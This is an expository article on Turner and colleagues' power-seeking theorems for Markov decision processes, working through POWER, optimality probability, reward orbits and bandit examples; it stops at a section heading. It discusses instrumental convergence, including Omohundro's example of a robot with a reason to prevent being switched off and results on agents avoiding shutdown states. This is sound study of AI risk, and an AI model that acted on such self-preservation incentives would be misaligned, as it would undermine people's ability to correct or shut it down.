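# Why power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes need actions that close off options

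## States, rewards and the formal meaning of power

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their options open. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot built to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it any wish to survive. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) makes the same case for resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

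The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims are convergent because reaching them raises the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation is that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives. Bostrom left open how wide the range of goals is and which situations count.

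Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to make both points exact in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They were also answering sceptics, including Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and Melanie Mitchell, whom they cite for the view that people fear power-seeking machines because they read human instincts into software. Their theorems replace the "wide range of goals" with a count over reward functions, and the "situations" with conditions on the structure of the environment. Where those conditions hold, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents the theorems as conditions under which instrumental convergence holds. The theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues state that their results do not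 prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### A robot with five states

The power-seeking theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model repeated choice. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In a simple example, a small robot starts at its Dock. It can power down, which takes it to the state Off, or go out to the Corridor. From the Corridor it must enter either the Kitchen or the Lab, and either door locks permanently behind it. At every step the robot collects the reward for its current state. Each action in this example has a certain outcome, though the theory also allows random outcomes.

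Off, Kitchen and Lab are terminal states, meaning that every action taken there leads back to the same state. Modellers often use a terminal state to represent shutdown, but the definition requires only that the state has no exit, so a robot in the Kitchen may still be running.

A state is reachable if some sequence of actions gets the agent there with positive probability. From the Dock, the robot can reach the other four states. From the Corridor it can reach only the Kitchen and the Lab, and from Off it can reach only Off. An option-closing transition is a move that makes some reachable states unreachable. Powering down is one, and so is going out, since the robot can then never return to the Dock or reach Off. However, going out leaves two states where the robot can stay permanently, the Kitchen and the Lab, while powering down leaves only Off.

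A policy assigns an action to every state. From the Dock, the robot's policies amount to three plans: power down, go out and enter the Kitchen, or go out and enter the Lab. Which plan is best depends on the rewards and on the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so an agent is more farsighted the closer γ is to 1.

Suppose the robot no longer controls where it goes. Each morning it is assigned a random room to clean, picks a tool, and earns a reward that depends on both. The next morning's room is drawn from the same distribution whatever tool it picked. This is a contextual bandit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it by that independence and gives the example of online advertising, where the web page is the context and the choice of advertisement is the action. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real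 World* (2026), treats a contextual bandit as an MDP that lasts a single step. Under both definitions, the action affects the reward but not the agent's next state.

### Value as visits times rewards

The visit distribution of a policy is the discounted count of how often the policy visits each state from a given start. For the robot at the Dock with γ = 0.9, the counts are:

| Plan | Dock | Corridor | Off | Kitchen | Lab |
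|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power down | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go out, enter Kitchen | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go out, enter Lab | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The robot reaches the Kitchen after two steps and stays, so its visits there add up to 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. Every row sums to 10, or in general to 1/(1 − γ), because step t adds γᵗ to the total wherever the agent is.

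A plan's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits times its reward. Suppose the rewards are 0.1 for the Dock, 0 for the Corridor, 0.6 for Off, 0.8 for the Kitchen and 0.3 for the Lab. Powering down is then worth 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.5, going to the Kitchen is worth 0.1 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.58, and going to the Lab is worth 0.1 + 8.1 × 0.3 = 2.53. The optimal value of the Dock, written V*, is the largest of these, 6.58, and the optimal policy is the one that attains it.

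With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, powering down becomes the better plan. It is worth 0.7 and the Kitchen plan only 0.5, because the unrewarded step through the Corridor now weighs more heavily. The two plans tie at γ = 0.75.

Writing value this way separates the environment from the goal. The table of visits depends only on how the robot can move, and the rewards enter afterwards. Turner and colleagues call the part without rewards a rewardless MDP. They hold it fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which rows of the table have the highest value and how often.

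### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a view common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each reward function stands for a goal, then V* measures how well an agent in a given state can achieve that goal, and the average of V* over many reward functions measures how well the agent can achieve goals in general.

As a measure of power the plain average has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, since the visits sum to 1/(1 − γ). The definition of POWER (in capitals, to separate it from the everyday word) repairs both:

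POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the current state s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a stated distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the current visit, which the agent cannot change. The discounted weights of the remaining visits sum to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9, and the factor in front scales that total back to 1. POWER is therefore the best weighted average of rewards that the agent can obtain from the next step onwards, averaged over reward functions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, however farsighted the agent is.

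Two values are worth computing by hand. Draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

- **Off.** The robot collects the same reward R for ever, so V* = R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and the factor turns this into R. The average of a uniform draw is 1/2, so Off has POWER 1/2.
- **The Corridor.** The robot will pick whichever room has the higher reward, M, and stay there. V* minus the Corridor's own reward is γM/(1 − γ), which the factor turns into M. The larger of two uniform draws is below x with probability x², and its average is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The Corridor has POWER 2/3.

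Neither answer depends on γ, but the second would if the choice were not permanent. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state where the agent can either stay put or step to a neighbouring state that always sends it back, so it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. The POWER of that state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is near 2/3 for a short-sighted agent and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, so the temporary option adds less than a lasting one would.

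Formally, an action "seeks more POWER" than another when the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. The average is 2/3 for going out and 1/2 for powering down, so going out seeks more POWER. The phrase describes only where an action leads, not any motive for taking it.

Empowerment is an older alternative to POWER from information theory. In a simple deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and they give an environment in which the result keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even. POWER uses a discount rate instead of a fixed number of steps.

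POWER assumes that the agent knows how to act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment in which one state leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another state leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, the second state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has not found the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 there and would do better at the first state. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for such agents, computed from the policies the agent knows.

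### Optimality probability

POWER is a property of a state. It differs from the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that the action is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a stated distribution.

For the robot at the Dock, with uniform rewards as before, going out beats powering down when the reward of Off is less than (1 − γ) times the Corridor's reward plus γ times the higher of the two rooms' rewards. A uniform draw from 0 to 1 falls below any number in that range with probability equal to that number, so the optimality probability of going out is the average of this weighted sum, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is close to 1/2 for a very short-sighted robot, 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and 2/3 in the limit as γ approaches 1.

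The Corridor's POWER is 2/3 and Off's is 1/2 at every discount rate. A robot with γ near 0 gains more POWER by going out, but going out has no more than an even chance of being optimal, because only the next reward matters to the robot and that reward is as likely to be higher in Off as in the Corridor. The figure 2/3 appears in both calculations only because the rewards run from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 10, the Corridor's POWER would be about 6.7 and the optimality probability would not change.

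POWER and optimality probability can rank two moves in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, so for most reward functions the state with more POWER is a detour. POWER averages the best attainable value, so a few large gains can raise it, whereas optimality probability depends only on which action is best. The claim that "optimal policies tend to seek POWER" is therefore not true by definition and needs a proof for each kind of environment.

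### Orbits and "most reward functions"

Everything so far depends on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution always gives a reward of 1 to Off and 0 to every other state, then Off has the maximum POWER and powering down is always optimal. A claim about what "most" goals favour has to avoid this dependence, which Turner and colleagues do by comparing each reward function with rearrangements of itself.

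The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: the player is killed at once by a ghost, survives and ends up with a cherry, or survives and ends up with an apple. If the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, the orbit contains six reward functions, one for each way of assigning the rewards.

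| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six reward functions favour staying alive, and this result hardly depends on the particular numbers. If a reward function makes death strictly best, swapping the ghost's reward with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival strictly best. Each reward function that favours death can therefore be paired with two different ones that favour survival.

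In these theorems, "most reward functions favour option B over option A" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour B as strictly favour A. Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the ordinary sense of "most" because an even split satisfies it, but stronger because the inequality must hold in every orbit, not just overall. Turner and Tadepalli also define a stricter version, in which the members that strictly favour B must outnumber those that strictly favour A by a factor of n. In the table, n is 2.

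Orbits in a full MDP are larger because the rewards of all states can be permuted. If the robot's five states all have different rewards, the orbit contains 120 reward functions. For γ close enough to 1, only the rewards of the three terminal states affect which action is optimal, and going out is optimal for 80 of the 120 reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also state their results for distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case. The same relabelling of states produces the orbit of a distribution, and a claim about "most" distributions compares how many members of the orbit give each option more POWER or make it optimal more often. When the rewards of all states are independent draws from one distribution, as in the calculations above, relabelling changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the claim becomes a plain inequality.

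Counting each permutation equally is an assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Designers try to write good reward functions rather than shuffling rewards among states at random, and the two rows of the table that favour death might be the ones somebody wants. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Turner and colleagues only partly answer the point about designers. They suggest that reward functions which avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to specify even for someone who is trying, but this is a conjecture about people that the theorems don't establish.

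## The one-step contextual bandit: no action gains power

The contextual bandit is the simplest decision problem on which to test these definitions. As one would expect, no action in a bandit gains any POWER, since actions do not affect the next state. The proof depends on how the modeller writes the bandit as an MDP. In one version, all actions lead to the same future. In the other, each action leads permanently to its own future, and no action gains more POWER than another because these futures are all the same size.

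### The same future after every action

The robot that cleans a random room each morning has a mop and a vacuum cleaner. The two rooms, the Kitchen and the Lab, are the states, and the two tools are the actions. Whichever room the robot is in and whichever tool it uses, it starts the next morning in either room with probability 1/2. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they have the same transition probabilities there. In a contextual bandit, all actions are equivalent at every state.

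The average POWER of the next state is therefore ½ · POWER(Kitchen) + ½ · POWER(Lab) after both mopping and vacuuming. The same argument works for any number of contexts and actions, any discount rate and any distribution of rewards. The equality is exact, so the result doesn't rely on a claim about "most" reward functions.

If the rooms' rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, both rooms have POWER 1/2, the same as Off. On average, the robot spends half its future mornings in each room whatever it does, so its expected reward is the average of the two. The Corridor leads to the same two rooms but has POWER 2/3, because the robot can pick the better one there.

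A bandit without contexts, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls a multi-armed bandit, is a more extreme case. It has a single state, and every action leads back to it. That makes the state terminal by definition, like Off, no matter how many levers the agent has or how often it pulls them.

These calculations attach rewards to rooms, as Turner and colleagues' theorems do, and that leaves the robot with nothing to decide. Its tool affects neither where it goes nor what it earns, so every policy is optimal. For the choice to matter, the reward must depend on the state and the action together. Write R(x, a) for the reward of action a in context x, and Q(x, a) for the value of taking that action and choosing optimally ever after. Then

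Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γC

where C is the optimal value of the next context, averaged over the contexts that might come up. C has no a in it, because the action does not affect which context comes next. To find C, let M be the average, over contexts, of the best reward available in each. The agent can expect M on the next step and then faces the same prospects again, so C = M + γC, which gives C = M/(1 − γ). The difference between two actions is

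Q(x, a) − Q(x, b) = R(x, a) − R(x, b)

and the discount rate has dropped out.

Suppose mopping earns 0.9 in the Kitchen and 0.2 in the Lab, while vacuuming earns 0.4 and 0.6. The best rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, so M is 0.75. In the Kitchen the values are:

| γ | γC | Q for the mop | Q for the vacuum cleaner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
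| 0.9 | 6.75 | 7.65 | 7.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 74.25 | 75.15 | 74.65 | 0.5 |

At the Dock, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the best plan. In the bandit, future rewards don't affect which tool to use, even when they are worth eighty times as much as today's reward.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes how the discount rate γ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. On this reading, the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or ten mornings when γ = 0.9, and γC is the reward the robot can expect to earn on later mornings. A robot with a high γ has a lot to lose from stopping, but neither tool changes the chance that it will stop. If one tool could also jam the off switch, the chance of another morning would depend on the action, and the problem would no longer be a bandit.

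The robot can expect more reward when it has more tools. If the reward for each pairing of room and tool is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the better of two tools yields 2/3 on average and the best of three yields 3/4. But the robot can't acquire a third tool by choosing between the two it has.

A modeller who wants to keep rewards on states can add a result state after each choice, such as "Kitchen, mopped", and put the reward there. Tomorrow's room then has the same probability distribution after every result state. POWER excludes the current state's reward, and the rest is identical for all result states, so the equality also holds in Turner and colleagues' framework. Their general theorem about POWER and open options doesn't apply here because it requires that the agent cannot return to the state where it made the choice, and the robot will return to the Kitchen. The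 direct calculation shows the equality without that condition.

This result requires the next context to be independent of the action, an assumption that can fail unnoticed in practice. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* discusses health apps that decide whether to send a person a prompt, given data such as heart rate or reported stress. A developer might model each decision as a separate bandit round. But the survey warns that poorly delivered prompts can make people disengage completely, for example by removing the app. Removing the app closes off every later round, which a bandit model cannot represent. In the survey's causal diagrams, the MDP differs from the bandit only by an arrow from the action to the next state, and whether that arrow belongs there depends on the users, not the algorithm.

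The derivation also assumes that the agent knows the rewards. A robot that is still learning them might vacuum the Kitchen once to find out what reward that earns. Its choice today affects what it knows tomorrow, so the discount rate matters again, because information is worth more to an agent that puts more weight on later rewards.

### A separate future after every answer

The other way to write a bandit is to end the episode after one action. POWER is defined for futures that never end, so the model must represent the time after the action, and it can use a terminal state to do so. If all actions led to the same terminal state, they would be equivalent again. Suppose instead that the agent faces a question with k possible answers, and each answer leads to its own terminal state. A developer who trains a language model on single answers could describe the task this way.

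Answer i is worth R(question) + γ/(1 − γ) · R(i). The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the same for every answer, so the answer with the highest reward is best at any discount rate γ between 0 and 1, as in the previous version.

No action in this environment leaves the agent with more options than another would, even though every action is irreversible. Before the agent answers, it can reach all k answers, and afterwards only one. With a hundred possible answers, for example, each answer closes off the other ninety-nine.

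Turner and colleagues compare futures that involve different states by relabelling the states. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. They prove that if the futures after action a contain a copy of the futures after action b, then a does at least as well as b in every orbit, both on POWER and on optimality. The POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to the choice after taking b. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states that follow a and b only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at the choice. Terminal answers meet both conditions.

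For any two answers, the theorem applies in both directions, because swapping the labels of answers 1 and 2 turns the single future after each into the single future after the other. Each answer's orbit count is therefore at least as large as the other's, so the two tie in every orbit. According to Turner and colleagues, the tie breaks when the larger set contains a future that the relabelled smaller set does not match, provided that this future is the unique best choice for some reward function. Here each answer leads to only one future, so there is no unmatched future to break the tie.

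We can check the count with the Pac-Man table by replacing its three outcomes with three answers. The question's own reward can stay fixed because it affects all the answers equally. Each answer is best in two of the six reward assignments, so no answer is favoured over another. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the k answers is optimal with probability 1/k. With uniform draws from 0 to 1, every answer has POWER 1/2.

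A particular distribution of rewards can still give one answer more POWER than another. Suppose the reward for the correct answer is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, and the reward for each wrong answer is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5. The correct answer has POWER 3/4, each wrong answer has POWER 1/4, and the correct answer is always optimal. Yet the agent has no more choice after a correct answer than after a wrong one. The POWER of a terminal state is its average reward, so the gap between 3/4 and 1/4 reflects only which answers this distribution rewards more. For any wrong answer, the same orbit contains a distribution that gives that answer the high rewards instead, so equally many distributions in the orbit favor each answer. When the next context is independent of the action, by contrast, no distribution of rewards can produce a gap.

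Irreversibility is therefore not enough to create an incentive to seek power. Some actions must also close off more than others. If we brick up the Lab in the Dock example, going out is still irreversible but leads only to the Kitchen. Going out then loses its advantage because the robot no longer has a second room to choose. With uniform rewards, the Corridor's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, the same as Off's, and the probability that going out is optimal falls to 1/2 at every discount rate.

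With the Lab open again, the Corridor and Off differ in POWER, but a robot with γ near 0 gives that difference almost no weight, so its choice at the Dock is still almost even. In a bandit with independent, identically distributed rewards, the actions don't differ in POWER.

The symmetry between answers depends on each answer having one certain outcome. One-shot choices between gambles are less regular and fit more naturally into the setting of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which uses finite decision trees with utilities on the final outcomes.

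### Five first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Bandits do show a statistical tendency that resembles the power-seeking results. Turner and Tadepalli demonstrate it with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects treasure. At the start, the player can go "down" a ladder, move "left" or "right" along a platform, "jump", or press "up", which does nothing. They compare "down" with the other four moves taken together.

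Suppose each move has its own reward and the agent takes the move with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. The swapping argument from the Pac-Man example still applies, but "down" has four alternatives where death had two, so each reward function that favours "down" yields four different ones that don't. If the five rewards are all different, there are 120 ways to assign them. "Down" is best in 24 of these, and one of the other moves is best in the remaining 96.

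Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of options to another if, whenever it favours the first set, permuting its parameters (here, the rewards) can make it favour the second. The reward maximiser is retargetable from "down" to the other four moves, and the four separate swaps give the factor of four. An agent that always goes down is not retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't affect it. An agent that picks at random also ignores the rewards, but it meets the definition trivially because it takes one of the other four moves with probability 4/5.

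They prove the same factor for an agent that has to learn the rewards by trial and error. It uses the ε-greedy method: on each trial it takes the move with the highest estimated reward, except that with a small probability ε it explores another move instead. In their set-up each move always pays the same amount and one try is enough to learn it, so the agent ends up with the best move if it has tried that move even once. At worst, the agent comes to the best move only by exploring, and then misses it on any given trial with probability 1 − ε/4. After T trials, the probability that it has learned to take the best move is at least

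1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

Turner and Tadepalli set T to 100 and treat this probability as close to 1, but they do not fix ε. The bound is 0.994 for ε = 0.2, 0.92 for ε = 0.1 and 0.22 for ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the learner would need about 1,840 trials for the bound to reach 0.99. The factor of four holds for a learner that explores enough, but one that hardly explores may keep choosing the move its initial estimates favoured, even if the rewards are swapped.

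The proof depends only on the number of moves on each side, not on where they lead, so the result doesn't concern power. "Up" does nothing at the start of the game, but it counts as much as a move that takes the player somewhere. Any other single move would lose to the remaining four by the same factor, and "down" against "jump" alone is a tie. The factor also depends on how many buttons the designer includes. Five extra buttons that all duplicate "left", each with its own reward, would raise it from four to nine without giving the player anything new to do.

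The example also shows the force of a general objection to orbit counts. David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such counts are "motivationally inert", because an agent maximises its own values and not rearrangements of them. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It shuts itself down, however many rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Similarly, if "down" has the highest reward, the reward maximiser goes down, and the 96 assignments that favour another move make no difference. The factor of four could help somebody predict the first move only if they do not know the rewards and have no reason to think one assignment more likely than another.

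### Counting outcomes instead of actions

The moves that most reward functions favour can change when rewards are assigned to outcomes instead of actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case in which the player will die unless the first move is "down". If each first move has its own reward, most reward functions still favour one of the other four moves. If the rewards are assigned to the situations in which the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down, because the player must do so to stay alive.

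For example, suppose a player who survives can reach any of nine final screens, only the final screen carries a reward, and no two screens have the same reward. Each screen is best equally often across an orbit, so the share of reward functions for which "down" is optimal equals the share of final screens that can be reached after it.

| What carries the reward | Options through "down" | Options through the other four moves | Share of the orbit that favours "down" |
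|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The final screen, with one "game over" screen for every death | 9 | 1 | 9/10 |
| The final screen, with a different "game over" screen for each fatal move | 9 | 4 | 9/13 |
| The final screen, as in the row above but with only one way to survive | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

The last row is the bandit with terminal answers. Every move there has exactly one outcome, so counting moves and counting outcomes give the same result. The counts can differ when several moves share an outcome or one move leads to several. The reversal also requires that "down" lead to more outcomes than the fatal moves do. If each fatal move had its own "game over" screen and a surviving player could reach only three screens, the fatal moves would lead to four outcomes and "down" to three, so the reversal would not hold.

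The first two rows are consistent because they describe different sets of reward functions. The agent earns its reward for making a move, whatever happens next, in the first row, and for where it ends up in the second. Swapping the rewards of two surviving screens changes what the player does later in the game but leaves the first move at "down". Turner and Tadepalli describe the optimal policies in this case as retargetable across future consequences but not across the immediate choice of action, so their main analysis of the game looks at longer-term results, such as whether the player leaves the first room.

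Turner and Tadepalli list situations in which their results are not worrying or do not apply. One is when a decision procedure is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes, which they say "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". "Less concerning" fits the bandit derivations, since a procedure can be fully retargetable over actions in a problem where no action gains any POWER. Retargetability over actions is less useful only in comparison with retargetability over final outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* lists clinical trials among the applications of contextual bandits, with the patient's features as the context and the treatment as the action, and there the doctor needs to be able to switch treatments as the estimated rewards change. But someone who wants a robot to clean a room has to be able to specify the clean room as the outcome, and a reward for the first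 move cannot specify it.

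## The smallest environment in which the incentive appears

Adding one state to a two-armed bandit is enough to make most goals favour one of the arms. In the original bandit, the agent starts at s0 and chooses between two arms, one leading to terminal state z and the other to terminal state m. Neither arm has an advantage. The modified environment adds a terminal state, n, and lets the agent either stay at m or move from there to n, while z is unchanged.

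In the robot example, s0 is the Dock, z is Off, m is the Kitchen and n is the Lab. The robot now enters the Kitchen straight from the Dock, and can either stay there for good or move on to the Lab, whose door locks behind it. Going to z closes off both m and n, while entering m closes off only z.

### The probability of entering m

Let Z, M and N be the rewards of z, m and n, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The reward of s0 doesn't matter, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

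Like Off, z has POWER 1/2 at every γ. At m the agent collects M once and then, for ever, whichever of M and N is higher:

V*(m) = M + γ · max(M, N)/(1 − γ)

POWER leaves out the first M, so m has POWER 2/3 at every γ, the same as the Corridor.

To find the better action, compare V*(m) with Z/(1 − γ), the value of z. Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that entering m is better when

Z < (1 − γ)M + γ · max(M, N)

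The right-hand side has the same average as the corresponding sum for going out through the Corridor, so entering m is optimal with the same probability, 1/2 + γ/6.

| γ | POWER of z | POWER of m | Probability that entering m is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

The first and last rows are limits. An agent with γ equal to 0 would care only about the reward of s0, which it already has, so every policy would be optimal. In his dissertation, Turner therefore defines optimality at γ = 0 by letting γ shrink towards 0.

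As before, short-sightedness leaves the difference in POWER intact and removes the incentive to act on it.

The γ/6 comes from one of the six possible orders of Z, M and N, which are all equally likely. Z is the highest in two orders, which makes z the best choice, and the lowest in another two, which makes m the best choice. If M > Z > N, the agent enters m and stays. The best choice depends on γ only when M < Z < N, because the agent must then accept a lower reward at m to reach a higher one at n. Entering m is best if γ exceeds (Z − M)/(N − M). With rewards of 0.2 at m, 0.6 at z and 1 at n, for example, the best action changes at γ = 0.5.

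With uniform draws, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between M and N, so this threshold is uniform between 0 and 1. γ therefore exceeds it with probability γ. Adding the probabilities from each order gives 2/6 + 1/6 + γ/6, the same formula.

For any other continuous distribution, the probability still starts at 1/2 and ends at 2/3, and only the path between them changes. If most rewards are small and a few are large, the middle one of three draws tends to lie close to the lowest, so the threshold is low and even a fairly short-sighted agent enters m. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early version of the theory, reports that agents in other small environments also begin to seek power at a smaller γ when high rewards are rarer.

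The six orders also give the orbit count. For any three different rewards, entering m is best in three of the six orders when γ is below the threshold and in four when it is above. Entering m is therefore best in at least half the orders, which is all that the general theorem about copies guarantees. The theorem applies here because swapping the labels of z and m turns "stay at z" into "stay at m", which is one of the futures available after entering m.

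The other future, moving on to n, is not an exact copy of staying at z, because the agent passes through m on the way. That step stops mattering as γ approaches 1, so the agent then has two copies compared with one, which gives the two-to-one result. Turner and Tadepalli prove that extra copies raise the guaranteed share in this long-run case. In one small environment, they guarantee three-quarters of every orbit, while Turner and colleagues had guaranteed only half.

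More exits from m would strengthen the incentive, but only as far as γ allows. With k exits, each to its own terminal state, m has POWER (k + 2 − 1)/(k + 2), or (k + 1)/(k + 2), and the probability of entering it is

1/2 + γk/(2(k + 2))

Ten exits raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.875 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.1 no number of exits can raise it above 0.55.

The incentive can appear with only three states. If m led back to s0 instead of on to n, entering m would be optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/(6(1 + γ)). The four-state fork is easier to analyze because the agent can never return to an earlier state.

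### Removing one ingredient at a time

The fork differs from a bandit in several ways at once. Removing them separately shows which ones the incentive depends on.

| Change to the fork | POWER of z | POWER of m | Probability that entering m is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 + γ/6 |
| Delete n | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Let γ fall to 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Give z an exit of its own | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
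| Make m's exit lead to z | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Deleting n restores the bandit with terminal answers, where the discount rate has no effect on the choice.

The discount rate γ matters in the fork because one arm leads to a state that takes two steps to reach. Turner gives an exact test for deterministic environments. Some reward function will make the best action at s0 depend on γ if one action lets the agent reach a state at the second step that it could not reach in one step from s0, or at the second step after taking the other action. State n meets this condition. The test has a second branch for environments where the agent can't stay in the states it reaches first. If n is removed, no reward function makes the choice depend on γ.

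The incentive disappears as γ approaches 0, even if the environment stays the same. Turner proves this for every deterministic environment with rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution. In the limit, all actions at a state are equally likely to be optimal if they lead to different states, because the agent picks the action with the highest next reward and each next state is equally likely to have it.

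Short-sightedness removes the incentive only when exact ties in the next reward are rare, which is why continuity is essential here. Suppose a coin toss sets each reward to either 0 or 1. Z, M and N then have eight equally likely combinations. Entering m is strictly better in three of them, going to z is strictly better in two, and the other three are ties. These counts are the same at every γ between 0 and 1, however small. In one of the three combinations that favour m, Z and M are 0 and N is 1. Both actions then give the same next reward, so the later reward determines which is better, even if the agent gives it almost no weight.

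Adding an exit from z to a fifth state o makes the two arms symmetric. Swapping z with m and o with n turns each arm's futures into the other's, so in every orbit the two actions are optimal for equally many reward functions. The agent now has more options than in the original fork, and choosing either arm closes off two states. The discount rate can still change the agent's choice. With rewards of 0.6 at z, 0 at o, 0.2 at m and 1 at n, the best action changes at γ = 0.5, as before. But for each reward function for which a farsighted agent chooses m, the same swap gives one for which it chooses z.

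A choice that depends on γ is therefore not sufficient for an incentive. Whether it is necessary is not fully settled. In 2019, Turner stated as a corollary that if no reward function makes the optimal policy change with γ, no action is more likely to be optimal than another. His dissertation proves this on the added condition that every plan is the single best one for some reward function. It lists the version without that condition, for deterministic environments, as a conjecture.

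If m's exit leads to z instead of n, an agent at m can stay or go to z, while an agent at z has no choice. The POWER of m is still 2/3, and going to z is still the only move that closes off any state other than s0. But entering m is best only when M is higher than Z, since if Z is higher, passing through m delays reaching z. The probability that entering m is best is therefore 1/2, even for a very farsighted agent, because the agent already had the option that m preserves at s0. Turner and colleagues' theorem on optimality does not cover such cases, because it requires that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action.

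The difference in POWER survived short-sightedness for a reason specific to the fork, which is that the second choice is available as soon as the agent arrives at m. Suppose the agent first has to spend one step in a waiting state, w, that leads only to m. Turner proves that waiting pulls POWER towards the average reward. After ℓ forced steps, the formula is

POWER(start of the wait) = (1 − γˡ) · average reward + γˡ · POWER(end of the wait)

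where l in the exponent stands for ℓ. With one step, w has POWER 1/2 + γ/6, and entering w is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ²/6. At γ = 0.5 that is 0.542, against 0.583 without the wait. A short-sighted agent at w has hardly more POWER than one at z, so delay reduces both the difference in POWER and the incentive to act on it.

A state that leads to more options can still have less POWER if the agent must wait to reach them. Turner compares a state where the agent can immediately choose between two terminal states with one where it must wait one step before choosing among three. Under uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 2/3 and the second has POWER 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

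### When the larger branch pays later

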